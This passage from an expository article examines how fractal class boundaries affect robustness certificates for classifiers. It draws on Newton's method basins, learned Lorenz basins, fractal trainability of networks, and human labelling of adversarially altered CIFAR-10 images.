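Image files restrict the inputs further. An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, which are multiples of 1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two different 8-bit images are therefore at least 1/255 apart, so Murray's false certificates at radii around 10^(−6) can't involve two such images. But the false certificates for the altered networks were all for pairs of 8-bit images, so restricting inputs to 8-bit images doesn't remove the rounding problem.

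A claim can be false over a continuous ball but true for every image file. Suppose CantorNet accepts only multiples of 1/255 for x and y, and computes exactly. At k = 10, the test square contains counterexamples at x = 78/255 and x = 177/255. From k = 14 on, it contains none, because every permitted x in the square reaches the middle third early enough for the final value of A to be 1. The continuous claim at 0.2 remains false because dents still lie between the grid points.

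A proof over the whole ball also covers the images in it that a file can store, but it proves more than is needed for image files. When a verifier reports a counterexample, a user who cares only about image files should check that a file can store it exactly, since rounding it to the nearest image may restore the original label. This restriction doesn't apply when a program receives measurements or resized images as floating-point numbers.

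## What if the true classes meet along a fractal boundary?

The irregular boundaries discussed so far belong to classifiers, but in some tasks the correct labels themselves meet along a fractal. A ragged decision boundary is a flaw in the network if the true categories are separate clusters with clean borders, as people often picture them.

### Newton's method

Newton's method solves an equation by correcting a guess again and again. For z³ = 1, where z is a complex number and so a point in the plane, each step replaces z with

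z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²).

The equation has three roots: 1, −1/2 + 0.866i and −1/2 − 0.866i. Almost every starting point leads to one of them, so predicting the root from the starting point is a classification task with two input coordinates and three labels.

Newton's method can lead from a starting point to a root other than the nearest one. From −1/2, the first step lands exactly on the root at 1, which is 1.5 away, although two other roots are only 0.87 away. *Fractal Basins of Attraction Associated with a Damped Newton's Method*, by Epureanu and Greenside, points out that one would naively expect each starting point to lead to the nearest root, with straight borders between the classes.

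The formula divides by zero at z = 0. Points close to 0 jump far away in different directions, and all three labels occur arbitrarily close to 0. Three points lead to 0 in one step (one of them is about −0.794), nine lead there in two steps, and 3^n in n steps. Each of these points is surrounded by a small, distorted copy of the pattern around 0, so the boundary has detail at every scale.

Epureanu and Greenside put the boundary's dimension at about 1.42. They also note that it has the Wada property, which means that every point on the boundary of one class is also on the boundary of the other two.

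Wagemakers, Srivastava and Sanjuán (2026), in *Basin Adjacency Graphs*, drew random pairs of nearby starting points and counted how often the two led to different roots. This gave an uncertainty exponent of 0.571. Halving the error in the starting point therefore reduces the share of uncertain cases by only a third, and cutting that share tenfold requires an error 56 times smaller.

Epureanu and Greenside tested a version that shortens any step that fails to bring z³ sufficiently closer to 1. The boundary was still fractal, and its dimension fell only to 1.29. The irregularity comes from the jumps rather than the positions of the roots, because in the limit of infinitely small steps, z³ would move straight towards 1 and every starting point off the borders would reach its nearest root.

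### Learning basins of attraction

The starting points that lead to one root form its basin of attraction. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016) write in *Basin entropy* that basins also describe water flowing past an obstacle, activity in networks of neurons, and competing populations. Someone who knows the outcomes of only some starting points might train a network to predict the rest.

Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, did this for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid. Its state consists of three numbers, and at the settings they used, it eventually settles into one of two steady states. A parameter r controls how complicated the basins are. On cross-sections of the basins, the network was 97% accurate at r = 12 and r = 16, but only 88% at r = 20, where large parts of the two basins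 are finely mixed. In those parts, the network gave each outcome a probability close to 0.5.

Across many values of r, accuracy fell as basin entropy, the measure of local mixing, rose. The fitted line was

accuracy = 1.085 − 0.85 × basin entropy.

At the maximum entropy for two outcomes, 0.69, the line gives an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing. It can't hold at very low entropy, where it gives more than 100%. We should expect some relationship of this kind, because a network that can't resolve the pattern inside a small box does best by predicting the more common outcome there. The proportions of the two outcomes in the box determine both how often that prediction is right and the entropy.

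Shena and colleagues see no substantial benefit in a larger network and describe the fractal structure as a natural barrier to accuracy. This barrier applies to learning from a limited number of examples. The equations determine the labels exactly, so an accurate simulation can predict outcomes that the network can't.

Adding training examples reduces errors more slowly at a fractal boundary than at a smooth one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example resolves the boundary only down to the spacing between examples. In the plane, halving its errors at a smooth boundary requires halving the spacing, which takes four times as many examples. At the Newton boundary, it requires a spacing 3.4 times smaller, which takes about 11 times as many examples.

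Knowing the equations approximately may not be enough either. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, studied a pendulum that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. Their model learned the motion step by step. When they gave it the exact form of the magnets' pull, it reproduced the basins accurately, even after training on a single trajectory. With a 1% error in that form, it did barely better than random guessing.

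A classifier can still have high average accuracy when the true boundary is fractal, if most inputs are far from that boundary. Tjahjono, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Mandelbrot and Julia*, trained standard classifiers to recognise members of the Mandelbrot set, the complex numbers c for which repeating z → z² + c from 0 never escapes to infinity. The best methods, trained on 10,000 examples and given the first four values of each sequence, were about 95% accurate, and most of their errors were near the boundary. The set fills about a quarter of the region they tested, so a classifier that always answered "escapes" would be right about three quarters of the time.

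### Fractals in training itself

Training a neural network also repeats one step many times, so its outcomes can show similar patterns. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons millions of times. The runs used the same data and starting weights but varied the learning rates of the two layers. Training converged at some settings and diverged at others, and the boundary between these settings was fractal over more than ten orders of magnitude. The same was true in five variations of the experiment.

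*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) puts the dimensions in the original experiments between 1.17 and 1.98 and also reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) finds that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss can produce such a boundary. Some parts of the boundary may not be fractal. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and points out that when the first layer's learning rate is tiny, training amounts to linear regression, whose boundary is not fractal.

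Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, varied the starting weights instead. In a network with only four weights, training could make the two hidden neurons identical, make them opposites, or diverge. They argue that the basins of these outcomes are riddled, meaning that every point in a basin has starting points for another outcome arbitrarily close to it. The uncertainty exponent was 0.080, so halving the share of uncertain outcomes would require specifying the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

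In another experiment, a 12-layer image network trained on MNIST digits, half of them with corrupted labels, had an exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten powers of ten. Changing the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer could store led to a different outcome in 47.7% of comparisons.

Ly and Gong overstate the problem when they say that no increase in precision can restore prediction. By Lebesgue's density theorem, almost every point in a basin has small neighbourhoods that the basin nearly fills, even if the basin is riddled. The share of changed outcomes must therefore approach zero as the perturbations shrink, though perhaps only at scales far below the precision of any computer.

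These boundaries lie in the space of learning rates or starting weights, not the space of inputs. A network trained this way can still have a simple decision boundary, and a certificate for it remains valid but doesn't carry over to a retrained copy. In the image experiment, networks trained from almost identical starting weights disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. Fractal trainability would affect input labels directly only if the task were to predict from the learning rates whether training will converge.

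### When a constant label is wrong

A certificate shows that the classifier assigns the same label to every point in a ball. If the true label changes inside that ball, the same certificate proves that the classifier makes errors there.

If a classifier gives a whole ball one label, its error rate there depends on how the true classes mix inside the ball. In the Newton task, rotating the plane by 120° about 0 cycles the three classes, so each class fills exactly a third of any disc centred on 0. A classifier that gives such a disc a single label is wrong on two thirds of it, however small the disc is. If CantorNet's labels at k = 10 were the truth, a classifier for which the robustness claim at (1/2, 3/4) held at distance 0.2 would be wrong on at least 0.87% of the ball of that radius around the point.

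Robust training can therefore favour a useless classifier. Suppose the true boundary is the middle-thirds Cantor set, class A covers 60% of the interval, and an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.056. The correct classifier makes no ordinary errors, but its adversarial risk is 78% because the attacker can move that share of inputs into the other class. A classifier that always answers A has an adversarial risk of only 40%.

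The conflict also arises with smooth boundaries, because any ball that crosses a true boundary is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies changes within the norm ball that alter the true label but not the classifier's. Some supposedly highly robust classifiers had high error inside the ball when judged against human labels. At small radii, a fractal boundary affects many more inputs than a smooth one.

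### Smaller balls, abstention and probabilities

One solution is to choose a different radius for each input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) argues that a single radius is either too large for inputs near a border or needlessly small for those far from it. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a constant label only in balls where the best possible classifier's label is also constant.

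At the Newton starting point −1/2, for example, the radius could be at most 0.294, the distance to the boundary point near −0.794. But choosing the right radius requires knowing the true boundary, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. If the true classes are riddled, no positive radius is small enough.

A classifier can also abstain near the boundary. In one of their maps of the Lorenz basins, Shena and colleagues gave a separate colour to points where the predicted probability was between 0.25 and 0.75. A classifier could decline to answer at those points. Abstaining within 0.0021 of the Cantor boundary would leave 26% of inputs without a label, compared with 0.41% if the boundary were a single point. If the classes were finely mixed everywhere, the classifier would have to abstain on every input.

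Reporting probabilities keeps more information. Individual outcomes may be unpredictable, but their proportions in a small neighbourhood can be stable. The averaging used in randomized smoothing guarantees a limit on how much these proportions change. If adding noise with σ = 0.1 to a starting point leads to one root half of the time, that share stays between 31% and 69% when the starting point shifts by up to 0.05. This holds however finely the basins are mixed, but the user gets a probability instead of a definite answer.

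*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes a weaker test, probabilistic robustness, which allows the label to change on a limited share of the ball. With a limit of 1%, a classifier that reproduced CantorNet's labels at k = 10 would pass at (1/2, 3/4). In the Newton task, a correct classifier would still fail on a small disc around 0.

### Do everyday images have this problem?

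The usual reply is that human labels for everyday images don't change at the distances robustness tests use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images with different labels are to each other. The table gives ℓ∞ distances on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

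| Dataset | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual test radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust up to distance r. An image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays correct. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all such images, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, in every pixel value.

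The measurements are weaker evidence about the true border than they seem, because any finite sample is sparse in so many dimensions. Among 50,000 random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube, even the closest two would typically be about 0.9 apart, so the points would pass this separation test even if a fractal rule determined their labels. The distances also give no information about the correct labels of altered images outside the dataset.

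Asking people to label altered images is more direct. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that its best network misclassified. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all the attacked images would be about 90%. The study classified 727 of the images as invalid, based on answers from people and GPT-4.

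The reply holds for most of these images, since people still recognised the original class after the attack. For about 7% of the 10,000 images, the original label may no longer be a fair standard, and a classifier that keeps it isn't necessarily right. A smooth border passing through the ball could also explain these exceptions. To show that human categories have fractal borders, researchers would need people to label many altered images at several distances from the originals, then measure how quickly disagreements disappear as the changes shrink.
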